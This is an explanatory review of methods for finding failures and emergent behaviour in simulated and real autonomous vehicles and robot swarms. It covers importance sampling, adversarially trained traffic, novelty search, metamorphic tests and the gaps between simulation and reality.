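The method is still statistically unbiased, which means its estimate would be correct on average over an unlimited number of repetitions. The formal condition, given by Corso and colleagues, is that the new distribution must be able to produce every disturbance that leads to failure. A bell curve centred on 4.75 meets this condition because it never quite reaches zero. Occasionally a run would land below −4.75 and receive a weight of several hundred trillion. These runs would bring the average up to the right value, but they are so rare that nobody will see one in practice.

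Testers who know about both danger zones can correct this by drawing half the gusts around 4.75 and half around −4.75, which brings the error back to 10% with the same 540 or so runs. Finding the zones is harder and should be done with a broad search before the estimation starts. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) combines the search and the estimation in one method, which maps where failures lie and how likely they are, and finds individual failures along the way.

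### Dense reinforcement learning

Finding failures in traffic is much harder than finding them in a single gust, because many vehicles make decisions many times a second. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles around a self-driving car to create dangerous situations at the right moments (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Reinforcement learning struggles with this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. They discarded those moments and trained only on the ones from which a crash could soon follow.

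The first test used a three-lane road, with a neural network controlling the eight vehicles nearest the car. The method discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward learned nothing. In one crash, a vehicle cut in ahead, another changed lanes behind and a third accelerated, boxing the car in. In another, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second vehicle moved into the space this had opened. Both crashes needed several vehicles, although the reward depended only on whether there was a crash.

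The researchers used importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. Most vehicles drove as people do in recorded traffic, and the network set how often the most threatening vehicle made a dangerous manoeuvre. The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests with ordinary traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
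| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The track tests used a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove among virtual vehicles, as in the vehicle-in-the-loop stage described earlier, so it could "crash" into them without damage.

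The claim that the method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster is well supported in simulation, at least at the lower end. For the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests with ordinary traffic and found that the weighted crash rates agreed with the results. The check mattered because one version of their training method had produced an estimate that was too low, an error in the same direction as the drone testers'. The larger speed-ups have no such check, because nobody can run 25 million tests on a track. They rely instead on a calculated figure for ordinary traffic.

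Two limits matter for emergent behaviour. The crash-rate estimates came from making one vehicle dangerous at a time, to keep training short, and not from coordinated groups like the one that boxed the car in. The researchers say extending the method to several vehicles is straightforward. Their tests also varied only the traffic and road layout, not the weather or other conditions.

### Work since 2023

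Several members of the same team have since turned the method into a proposed independent safety test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine a driving test of set manoeuvres with a longer drive through simulated traffic that estimates a crash rate by importance sampling, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. In *Part II* (2026), they applied both tests to a newer version of Autoware, in simulation and on a track. The software passed 6 of the 14 manoeuvres and had about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the rate for human drivers. The tests also uncovered unsafe scenarios that the researchers had not known about.

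This shows that the framework can identify a poor driver, but it is a weak test of whether the framework can measure a good one. A system that crashes every 330 miles would crash about 100 times in 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving, which is enough to estimate its crash rate with a 10% error.

Importance sampling in this framework also has a blind spot, similar to the second danger zone in the drone example. The simulator selects which vehicle to make dangerous by estimating how likely a crash would be if a human-like driver were in the car. Situations that would challenge a person therefore become more frequent, while those that a person would handle easily but the machine handles badly still occur only at their natural rate. This omission may not be small, since Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving self-driving vehicles happened without unusual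 road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

The set manoeuvres are less suitable for finding emergent behaviour. A vehicle that cuts in, for example, keeps a constant speed and doesn't react to the car, which makes the test easy to repeat on a track but prevents feedback between the two. The confidence a pass provides also depends on assuming that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. For cutting in, the researchers assume that there are no failures near a case the car has passed. That seems optimistic for interacting vehicles, because a slight change in timing can turn a harmless encounter into a crash.

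Other researchers have focused on searching over several vehicles at once without producing absurd traffic. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains surrounding vehicles, singly or in groups, to make a driving policy perform badly. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that falsification often scales poorly to the paths of many vehicles, and adds a penalty that grows as the generated traffic departs from normal traffic. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts its dangerous vehicles to manoeuvres that are likely under a model of human driving. In the first phase of its evaluation, however, the car under test only replays a recorded path. A collision in that phase shows that the generated traffic obstructs the recorded path, but a car that could react might have avoided it by braking.

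Researchers now also use language models to generate scenarios. Early systems turned a written description into a scenario without learning from the result, whereas *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses the results to guide the next attempt. A small model, GPT-5 nano, generates instructions for two vehicles near the car under test, giving each a speed and one of eight positions around the car for every ten seconds of a one-minute run. When the search stops improving, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, uses the recent results to generate a new approach, such as having one vehicle cut in while the other blocks the escape route.

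On a simulated highway, 91% of these scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for PAFOT, an evolutionary search over the same positions, and 64% for ChatScene, an earlier language-model system. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour, 179 against 136. Its results varied more from run to run, apparently because some runs converged on placing a vehicle right beside the car and hitting it at once.

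The study provides little evidence that the stronger model helps. Ghazal and colleagues report that scenarios written with its advice accounted for over 77% of the collisions. But at the higher of the two speeds they tested, those scenarios also made up 78% of all scenarios, and they ended in a collision slightly less often than those the small model wrote alone (91% against 93%). The small model wrote most of its unaided scenarios while the search was already going well, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether the advice helps or hurts.

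A high collision rate is also an odd goal for a safety test, because two vehicles that are free to ram a third will usually succeed. The researchers therefore counted how many collisions the car could have avoided. They considered a collision avoidable if the car had either 5 metres of free space to the side or enough room to stop at some moment in the last two seconds. By this rough rule, 40% of the collisions were avoidable when the car drove at up to 60 miles an hour, and 80% when it drove a fifth slower. The method doesn't model how likely the scenarios are, so it can find examples of failures but can't estimate a failure rate. The main tests also used the simulator's built-in autopilot instead of a driving system intended for the road.

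### What these methods need

A search finds useful failures only if the requirement it tries to break is well chosen. The pedestrian requirement above is flawed in two ways. A car that never moves will rarely break it, and a person who walks up to a parked car breaks it through no fault of the car's. Testers usually need to pair a rule about what must not happen with a rule about what must, such as reaching the destination in time. They may also need to limit the side effects of safety measures. ACAS X could prevent more near collisions by warning pilots earlier, but it would also produce more unnecessary alerts, which a requirement about collisions alone would not cover. Searching for failures does not help find behaviour that breaks no stated requirement, such as the golf cart's track in the grass, so testers need different methods for that.

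Estimating a probability also requires a plausible model of the disturbances, and estimates for rare events are extremely sensitive to that model. In the drone example, suppose that real gusts vary 10% more than the model assumes, with a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. The probability of exceeding 4.75 rises from about 1 in a million to nearly 8 in a million. More simulation would not reveal the mistake, and real data may not either, since recordings of normal driving contain few extreme events.

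Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and try to correct for it. In their simulator, each vehicle occasionally ignores one of its six nearest neighbours for a short time, as an inattentive driver would. They adjust how often this happens until the simulated mix of crashes matches real crash statistics. This is better than simulating only normal driving, but different combinations of errors could produce the same mix. The statistics also describe crashes among human drivers, who may behave differently around driverless cars.

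The space of scenarios also has to be small enough to search. In the study by Feng and colleagues, eight vehicles with 33 possible actions each could combine them in about 1.4 trillion ways every tenth of a second. Researchers shrink the space, for example by making only one vehicle dangerous at a time or allowing only eight positions around the car, but each simplification rules out some failures. *Teach-to-Crash* cannot find a pile-up that needs three other vehicles, however good its language models are.

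Corso and colleagues describe measures of how thoroughly a search has covered its space, such as the size of the largest gap between tested scenarios, but these become hard to calculate when a scenario has many variables. Without such a measure, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. When Lee and colleagues found no near collision from 82 of their 100 two-aircraft starting positions, they could not tell whether those encounters were safe or whether the adversary had missed a failure.

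## How are behaviours found that nobody thought to specify?

The golf cart's track in the grass broke no stated requirement, so testers would have no rule for judging it. Software engineers call this the test-oracle problem. A test oracle is the rule or person that decides whether an observed behaviour is acceptable, and the problem arises when testers have no dependable one. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned policies, cites work on the problem from 1982.

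Correct behaviour is especially hard to define for autonomous machines because they often have several acceptable things to do. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a robot in a crowd may have several equally good paths, and that human experts sometimes disagree about the right manoeuvre in a new situation. Unforeseen behaviour is even harder to test for, because nobody can write a score to guide a search for behaviour they haven't imagined.

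Testers therefore use a computer to pick out runs that look suspicious for some general reason, such as being unlike all the others, and a person then decides which of them matter.

### The hide-and-seek experiment

Unforeseen behaviour sometimes appears without anyone searching for it. In the best-known case, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The hiders scored a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. Agents could also move boxes and ramps or lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so.

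In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders at first only ran away and the seekers only chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters from boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps, and by about 110 million the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the area. The researchers expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

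Agents could ride boxes because the simulator let them move by applying a force to themselves, even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent that held on to the box beneath it could therefore push itself and the box along. A wheeled robot couldn't do this, because its wheels need the ground to push against, so box riding would be a false alarm in a simulated test of such a robot. Packt Hub lists other tricks that OpenAI reported, including hiders that exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the playing area.

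Competition is an effective way to produce unexpected behaviour, because each new strategy gives the other team a new problem to solve. But it favours behaviour that helps one side win, so it is less suited to finding side effects that help neither, such as a worn patch of grass. Unexpected behaviour can also go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the boxes moved, but box riding raised that figure only slightly. They warned that judging behaviour by watching would become impractical as simulations grew. More recent work on robot groups has tried to automate part of this observation.

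### Novelty search

Novelty search rewards a run for being different from earlier runs. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) traces it to work by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley in 2008. Applied to testing, it works as follows:

1. Testers choose what to vary, such as the robots' control rules or the size of the group, and simulate a first batch of random settings.
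2. A program summarises each run as a vector, which is a list of numbers such as the robots' average speed and how spread out they are.
3. The program compares each vector with an archive of earlier ones and gives the run a high score if even its nearest neighbours are far away.
4. It combines and alters the settings of the high-scoring runs to produce the next batch, then repeats the process for many batches.
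5. A clustering algorithm sorts the archive into groups of similar runs and picks a typical run from each.
6. A person watches the typical runs, labels the behaviour in each and decides whether it is acceptable.

The score in step 3 is the average distance from a run's vector, b, to its k nearest neighbours in the archive, b₁ to bₖ:

novelty(b) = (1/k) × [distance(b, b₁) + distance(b, b₂) + … + distance(b, bₖ)]

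For example, with three runs of a small robot group and k = 2, each run's score is its average distance from the other two. In run A the robots huddle and move slowly, in B they huddle and move fast, and in C they spread out and move slowly.

| Run | Average speed | Average distance from the group's centre | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cm/s | 20 cm | (7 + 24) / 2 = 15.5 |
| B | 9 cm/s | 20 cm | (7 + 25) / 2 = 16 |
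| C | 2 cm/s | 44 cm | (24 + 25) / 2 = 24.5 |

C is the most novel, so the search would try more settings like C's. If the program had recorded the distance from the centre in metres, A and C would be only 0.24 apart. B would be the most novel, with a score of 7.0 against 3.6 for each of the others, even though the robots had behaved in the same way. Engineers can rescale the numbers to remove the effect of units, but somebody still has to decide how much a difference in speed matters compared with a difference in spread.

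The scores also change as the archive fills. By the hundredth run in which the robots spread out, that behaviour is no longer novel, so the search keeps moving to different ones.

Researchers first used novelty search to solve problems, especially those where small improvements lead to a dead end. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports that it avoided such dead ends when evolving controllers for robot groups. Many later versions also reward quality, which *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) says may make the results more useful but also complicates the method. For a tester, "quality" could mean coming close to breaking a known requirement. The search would then collect many different near-failures instead of converging on one.

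### From simulated swarms to real ones

Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors*, describe what they call the first trial of this kind of discovery on a real robot swarm. They used eight small wheeled robots costing about $80 each. Each robot had one sensor, which detected only whether another robot was ahead. The whole controller was four numbers: a forward speed and a turning rate for when the robot saw another, and a second pair for when it didn't. A robot on its own drove in a circle, so any more interesting pattern had to come from interaction.

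To avoid choosing by hand what to measure, the researchers had a neural network learn how to summarise a run. They simulated 6,000 random controllers and kept three small grey images from the second half of each run. A program made two altered copies of each set of images by cropping and rotating them. The researchers trained the network, without labels, to produce similar vectors for copies of the same run and dissimilar vectors for copies of different runs. The method still makes assumptions about what matters. It treats a rotated pattern as the same pattern, and three still images from the second half of a run will usually miss a brief collision in the first half.

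Each search simulated 5,000 controllers, scored them against their 15 nearest neighbours and returned ten typical ones. The team ran three searches with the learned summary and three with an older summary of five hand-picked measures, such as average speed and group rotation. Half of the 60 controllers returned, 15 from each kind of summary, produced a recognisable group pattern. The patterns were gathering, circling in a ring and spreading out. Searches with the learned summary found an average of 2.6 of these patterns. Those with the hand-picked measures found an average of 1.6 and never found spreading out.

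The researchers then loaded all 30 controllers onto the real robots unchanged. Twenty produced the expected pattern on the first attempt and 27 within three. The team had first matched its simulator to measurements of the robots. When they repeated the searches in a simulator without most of those corrections, only 4 of 18 controllers worked on the first attempt and 5 within three. Two of the patterns from the uncorrected simulator never worked on the real robots, because they relied on robots sliding along walls or past one another without friction. Novelty search is particularly vulnerable to such errors, because behaviour that only a flawed simulator allows will often look new.

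These results are good evidence that group patterns can carry over from a simple simulator to real machines. They are weaker evidence that the method finds unforeseen behaviours, because researchers already knew that robots of this kind could produce all three patterns. The team also made the robots easier to simulate. For example, it limited them to 9 centimetres a second, less than half their top speed, because they failed to detect one another at higher speeds. Testers assessing a finished product usually can't modify it this way.

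The labelling would also need to change for safety testing. Mattson and colleagues labelled a run "random" if the robots crashed into walls, stood still or formed no pattern, and did not try those controllers on real robots. That suits a search for useful swarm behaviour, but a safety tester would probably want to examine the crashes first.

### What novelty search cannot guarantee

An earlier study, *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (Mattson, Clark and Brown, 2023), shows how much the results depend on the summary and on the people who label the runs. The researchers simulated groups of 24 robots in which some followed one controller and the rest another. Each search tried 5,000 of about 189 billion possible settings. The researchers then watched 20 typical runs from each search and counted the distinct behaviours.

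With the hand-picked measures, novelty search found about eight behaviours, while filling the archive with random settings found six or seven. With a general-purpose image network as the summary, novelty search found only four to six, while random settings found seven to nine. This is probably because aimless movement can keep registering as new in a network that was never trained on swarms. The search pursued this apparent novelty, and well over half of the typical runs it returned showed nothing of interest. Baker and colleagues had met a similar problem in the hide-and-seek simulation. When they rewarded agents for reaching rarely visited states, the agents moved boxes readily if only the boxes' positions counted, but much less if everything the agents could observe counted.

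Clustering can also hide rare behaviours. A behaviour that appears in three runs out of 5,000 is unlikely to be typical of any of 20 clusters, so it will probably go unseen. Mattson, Clark and Brown therefore showed a person the three most novel runs after each of 50 batches. This found 16.7 behaviours on average, 91% more than the best automatic search, but the person saw 150 runs instead of 20. Watching more runs accounts for part of the improvement, because someone who watched 150 random runs found 12 behaviours.

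Even the best method missed some behaviours. The researchers identified 23 across all their experiments, about six more than a typical search with a person involved found, and nobody knows how many others were possible. One pattern, in which some robots follow the walls while the rest stay in the middle, appeared in the automatic results only when the settings were random.

The counts are also subjective. The researchers did the labelling themselves, and other people might combine two of their patterns or see a hazard in a run the researchers dismissed. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) proposes using people's judgements to train the summary. This should help the search find behaviours that people consider different, but it may also make the search miss behaviours that people overlook.

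### Outliers and boundaries

Simpler statistical methods can also find suspicious runs. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends automated outlier search, which looks for results far from the rest. One measure of how far is the z-score, a result's distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. If warehouse deliveries take 10 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 1 minute, a 16-minute delivery has a z-score of 6 and is worth checking.

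This works well for rare problems but can miss common ones. Suppose 80 of 100 simulated deliveries take 10 minutes and the other 20 take an hour because two robots block a doorway. The average and standard deviation are both 20 minutes, so the blocked deliveries have a z-score of only 2. A tester who investigates only scores above 3 would miss a fault that affects one delivery in five. Using the median instead of the average would help in this case. Methods that look for unusual runs would not catch the golf cart wearing away the grass, because it does so on every run.

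The guidebook combines outlier search with boundary search, which looks for places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the result. For example, a drone may land safely in winds of up to 11 metres a second and tip over at 12. Testers can notice such a change without knowing in advance what will go wrong. The Department recommends using the results to choose physical tests, since a small error in the simulator matters most near a boundary. It also warns that the method needs sufficiently representative models.

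### Sweeps over group size, delay and density

For groups of machines, the obvious conditions to vary are how many there are, how closely packed they are and how late their information arrives. A sweep runs the simulation at regular steps across the range of each condition.

Delay shows why this is worth doing. Suppose a robot keeps its distance from a neighbour by correcting any error in proportion to its size, but its measurement is τ seconds old:

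rate of change of error = −K × (error τ seconds ago)

K is how strongly the robot corrects its error, and τ is the delay. The error shrinks to zero if K × τ is less than π/2, and swings more and more widely if it is greater. With K at 2 per second, the limit is a delay of about 0.79 seconds. A robot tested at 0.6 seconds may wobble a little before settling, but at 0.8 seconds it never settles.

Suppose the robots share a radio channel and each one adds 20 milliseconds to everyone's delay. A group of 39 has a delay of 0.78 seconds and stays stable, but one more robot pushes the delay over the limit. Testers who increased the number of robots but kept the delay fixed would never find this. They therefore need to vary conditions together, which quickly increases the number of runs. Testing every combination of 20 values each of group size, delay and density, with ten repeats to allow for chance,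 takes 80,000 runs.

A sweep over two conditions can be drawn as a map called a phase diagram, which shows which behaviour occurs where. Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, made one from 56 simulations of robots that can form a rotating ring. They varied forward speed and turning rate, and measured how far the group was from a perfect circle:

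error = (distance of the farthest robot from the centre − distance of the nearest) / distance of the nearest

An error below 0.2 counted as a good ring. Elsewhere on the map, the robots formed an oval, collided in clusters or split into separate groups. Vega and colleagues point out that people may assume a failed swarm needs more robots when the problem is something else, such as its speed.

### Metamorphic tests

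Metamorphic testing checks whether a known change to the input changes the result in the way it should. Yousefizadeh and colleagues explain it with a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that sines repeat every 2π, so the program should give the same answer for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π. In general, a metamorphic relation between two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the program's outputs, f(x₁) and f(x₂), has this form:

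if x₁ and x₂ are related in a certain way, then f(x₁) and f(x₂) must be related in a certain way

This can reveal emergent behaviour that no tester has thought of. Suppose a tester specifies that adding a second robot to the warehouse must not stop the first from reaching its destination. The deadlock at the doorway breaks this relation because the first robot arrives only when it is alone. The test therefore finds the deadlock without a time limit. *Gimitest* describes applying the same change repeatedly, which here would mean adding a third robot, then a fourth. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that a computer can generate and check huge numbers of such tests without a person judging each result.

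Adigun (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, tried one metamorphic relation on a single simulated drone and another on several drones together. The tests exposed weaknesses in both the obstacle-avoidance method and its implementation.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues use metamorphic tests to compare two versions of a self-driving system. Their program, CoCoMagic, searches for a scenario and a change to it, such as an added pedestrian or different weather, that make one version violate a relation much more than the other. It starts from recorded driving situations and penalises scenarios that differ greatly from them. In a driving simulator, it found more distinct and severe differences than the simpler search methods they tried. But the comparison does not reveal faults that both versions share equally.

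A system can pass a metamorphic test and still be wrong, as a program that answers 0 to every question passes the sine test. A violation may also mean that the relation was wrong. Adding a second doorway to the warehouse, for example, could slow deliveries down if every robot then heads for the same shortcut. The tester would learn something about the group, even though no program contains an error. Somebody still has to think of each relation, although that takes less foresight than thinking of each failure.

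### The case for exploring on physical robots

Vega and colleagues argue that people should use real robots to explore swarm behaviour as well as to confirm it. Small differences between robots can grow as the robots interact, and the researchers doubt that even an expensive simulator could predict the result well enough to rely on.

They have some evidence for this. When they tried nine points from their phase diagram on real robots, only five gave the result the simulator had predicted. A fault also led them to a new behaviour. One robot in a real ring kept failing to see the robot ahead of it and drifting inwards, which broke up the ring. The researchers then went back to the simulator to try different controllers on one robot, and found one that made it settle in the middle while the others circled it in a bull's-eye pattern. They say they would have missed this without the physical runs.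 A search that gave every robot the same controller could easily have missed it too.

Vega and colleagues acknowledge that physical runs are too slow for a wide search. If each run took 15 minutes to set up and complete, the 5,000 runs in one of the novelty searches described above would take about 31 working weeks. Vega and colleagues therefore use a fast, rough simulator to decide which physical experiments to try first, and accept that it will often be wrong.

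The two approaches are similar in practice, and several researchers worked on both. Both start by measuring real robots and end by running them. The main disagreement is over how much to expect from a simulated result, and it can't be settled by comparing the two studies' success rates, because they tested different things. Mattson and colleagues, who had 20 first-time successes out of 30, tried only controllers that had produced a pattern in simulation, whereas Vega and colleagues, who had five matches out of nine, also checked settings where the simulator predicted failure.

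The strongest argument for early physical runs is that they show testers which imperfections to include in the simulator. After seeing one robot lose sight of its neighbour, a team can add faulty sensors to the conditions it varies and search thousands of combinations with little effort. Someone still has to watch, though. With one robot in the middle of the ring, the nearest distance to the centre is almost zero, so the error in the formula above becomes enormous. A program relying on that measure alone would have recorded the bull's-eye as a failed ring.

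## Where does simulation depart from reality, and what can be done about it?

Every simulator is wrong about something, so testers need to know which errors could change a result. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe the gap as many smaller ones, in the physics, the sensors, the motors and the design of the whole system. They distinguish it from the performance gap, which is how much a given policy's results differ between the two worlds:

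performance gap = |average score in simulation − average score in reality|

The effect of a reality gap on performance does not depend only on its size. A robot that navigates by lidar will usually drive just as well if the simulated walls are a very different colour from the real ones. But in one example below, leaving out a delay of only a tenth of a second hides the failure of a whole group.

### Contact and vehicle dynamics

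Simulators are weakest at modelling contact between objects. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and surfaces alternately stick and slip. To save computing time, simulators usually reduce these effects to a few contact points and a simple friction rule. Aljalbout and colleagues note that this can produce forces and grip failures that have no physical cause.

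Even a good friction rule gives wrong results if its value for grip is wrong. A car's stopping distance is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the grip of the tyres and g is gravity. At 15 metres a second, a car with a grip of 0.7 stops in about 16 metres, and one with a grip of 0.4 needs about 29. If a simulator uses 0.7 for a wet road where the real grip is 0.4, it will miss collisions with obstacles about 16 to 29 metres ahead when braking starts. Contact errors can also change how machines in a group affect one another. If the simulated robots' sides are too slippery, two that meet in a doorway may squeeze past each other where real ones would jam.

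Simulators also tend to treat a robot's body as perfectly rigid and its battery as always full. Real motors weaken as the voltage drops, and the drop depends on load, temperature and the battery's age. A fleet that starts its shift fully charged may slow down all at once in the afternoon, causing a queue that the simulator never produces.

The main remedy is parameter fitting, which engineers also call system identification. They record a real run, replay the same commands in the simulator, and adjust its parameters, θ, until the two runs agree as closely as possible. That means minimising the average squared difference over the N time steps:

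error(θ) = (1/N) × the sum of (simulated state − real state)²

A simulator can fit test data well and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose a 5-kilogram robot's motors push with 10 newtons, so it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. A simulated robot with twice the mass and twice the force accelerates at the same rate, so engineers can't distinguish the two by testing one robot alone. But if each one pushes a stationary 5-kilogram robot, the real one accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and the simulated one at 1.33. Engineers who want to study interaction therefore need to fit the simulator to runs in which the machines interact.

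Sometimes no parameter values will make the simulator match recorded data because its model leaves something out. Engineers can then train a neural network to predict the simulator's error and add the prediction as a correction, called a residual model. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one that corrects the simulated aerodynamic forces on a fast quadcopter. This can work well in conditions like those in the recordings. But if the recordings contain only one drone, the network can't learn the effect of the air that a second drone pushes down on the first.

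### Timing and computing hardware

Many simulators can pause the simulated world while the machine's software decides what to do, so slow decisions don't delay its reactions. On the road, a car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 3 metres while its computer spends 0.15 seconds identifying a pedestrian. A machine's motors add more delay because they need time to build up force. Manufacturers' motor controllers also contain filters and limits that a robot's designers often can't inspect.

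Delays from different sources add up. For *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots*, Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2014) flew ten quadcopters that steered themselves using one another's positions. They measured a lag of about 1.5 seconds between the commanded speed and the aircraft's actual speed. Their speed controller caused only a small part of this lag. The rest came from the aircraft's slow reaction to steering signals, infrequent satellite position readings and inertia.

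To correct the timing, engineers record how long each step takes in hardware-in-the-loop tests, then put these delays into a faster simulator. They should use the full range of recorded delays instead of the average, because a rare long pause may do the most damage. On the quadcopters, information from other aircraft sometimes failed to arrive for a second or more because the onboard computer was busy with other tasks. Engineers also need to include the whole group in the measurements, since a robot with 20 neighbours has more messages to process than one on a test bench.

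The simulated robots' software also needs to match the real robots' software. Aljalbout and colleagues list different control rates, missing filters and safety checks that exist only on the real machine. For example, engineers often give real robots virtual walls, boundaries that the software won't let them cross. If the simulator leaves these out, it won't show other robots piling up behind one that has stopped at a wall.

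### Sensing

A simple simulated camera has no lens flare and captures the whole image at once, while many real cameras record it row by row, which distorts fast movement. Simulated lidar often uses perfectly thin rays, but real beams spread out, reflect differently from different materials and suffer interference. A test with one robot won't reveal interference from other robots' lidars.

Simulators also tend to make sensor noise too simple. They often add a fresh random error to each reading, whereas real errors can persist and depend on temperature, movement or lighting. Suppose a drone's satellite position is typically wrong by 2 metres. Averaging 100 readings cuts the error to about 0.2 metres if the errors are independent, but doesn't help if the same error persists throughout. A drone that stays inside its boundary in a simulation with independent errors could therefore stray over it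 in reality.

Treating each drone's position error as independent can also cause false alarms. Two drones flying side by side may share most of their position error, so their estimate of the distance between them stays accurate. If the simulator gives each an independent error of 2 metres, their estimated separation will typically be wrong by about 2.8 metres, and the simulator may report collisions that would not happen in reality.

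Engineers can fit a sensor model to measurements, as they would a friction model. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a study that used real measurements to calibrate a simulation of lidar in road spray. To make the surroundings more realistic, engineers increasingly use neural scene reconstruction. They record a real street from a car with cameras and often lidar, then train a program to reproduce the images. The program can then render the street from positions the recording car never occupied, so a simulated car can brake or swerve and still receive a realistic view.

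Reconstruction is least reliable far from the recorded route, where there is little data. It also captures appearance much better than physical behaviour. Aljalbout and colleagues report that methods for inferring how objects move, such as which way a door opens, still leave a considerable gap between simulation and reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that real-world content alone does not show that simulated and physical tests would lead to the same verdict.

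Developers who train robots in simulation often avoid part of this problem by using depth measurements instead of colour images, because depth is easier to simulate. Testers rarely have this option because changing the sensor would change the system under test.

### Other actors

Simulated people are usually much simpler than real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues say simulated people often follow set paths, with a few basic reactions to the robot. A self-driving car that forces its way into traffic will appear safe if the simulated drivers always give way. If they never give way, a car that drives reasonably may wait at a junction until the test ends and wrongly appear faulty.

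The main remedy is to learn a traffic model from recordings of real driving. The model predicts a range of likely next moves for each vehicle from the road layout and the recent movements of nearby vehicles. The simulator picks one move per vehicle, moves all the vehicles forward, and repeats, so they can respond to the car under test. Some researchers also train these models on people's judgements of which simulated traffic looks more realistic.

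Learned traffic can still behave unrealistically in ways that are hard to notice in a single vehicle. Suppose a simulated driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance each second of doing something no real driver would do. A 30-second run with 20 vehicles has 600 chances for this to happen, so about 45% of runs (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰) will contain at least one such error. A search for crashes will tend to pick those runs.

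The recordings also mostly show people reacting to other human drivers, so they may provide little evidence about what happens when a tenth of the cars on a road use the same cautious software. Drivers might learn to cut in front of those cars, causing braking that spreads through the traffic. A model trained on older recordings is unlikely to produce this behaviour.

### Communications and the sixteenth robot

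Simulators usually deliver messages immediately and intact, but real messages can arrive late or not at all. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators almost never include the fallbacks that real robots often have, such as slowing to a stop when messages stop arriving. If steel shelving blocks the radio signal in a warehouse aisle, every robot that enters the aisle may stop there.

*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) points out that many flocking models leave out communication delay. This omission can be serious.

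Suppose a group of robots has to gather at one point. Each robot adds up its distances from all the others, counting direction, and moves at a speed equal to the total. Every link has unit weight, meaning that a neighbour 1 metre away adds 1 metre a second. With n robots, this is the same as moving towards the group's average position at n times the distance to it. The average never moves because the robots pull on one another equally, so it becomes the meeting point. If "error" is a robot's distance from this point:

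rate of change of error = −n × error

Now suppose all the positions a robot uses, including its own, are T seconds old:

rate of change of error = −n × (error T seconds ago)

This is the same equation as for the delayed robot in the previous section, except that the group's size has replaced the strength of the correction. The group settles only if n × T is less than π/2, so the delay must satisfy:

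T < π/(2n)

Olfati-Saber and Murray derived the general version in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). For any network with two-way links, the limit is π/(2λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that records which robots are linked. When every robot is linked to every other, λ equals n.

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the limit falls between 15 and 16 robots. The table shows how quickly errors eventually shrink or grow.

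| Robots | No delay | Delay of 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Errors halve every 0.07 s | Swings halve every 0.2 s |
| 15 | Errors halve every 0.05 s | Swings halve every 2 s |
| 16 | Errors halve every 0.04 s | Swings double every 5 s |
| 20 | Errors halve every 0.03 s | Swings double every 0.4 s |

At the limit, the robots' information is a quarter of a cycle out of date. A robot passing through the meeting point is still responding to its position at the far end of the swing, so it moves at full speed and overshoots.

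A simulator without delay passes every group size. It also shows larger groups settling faster, which would encourage designers to add robots.

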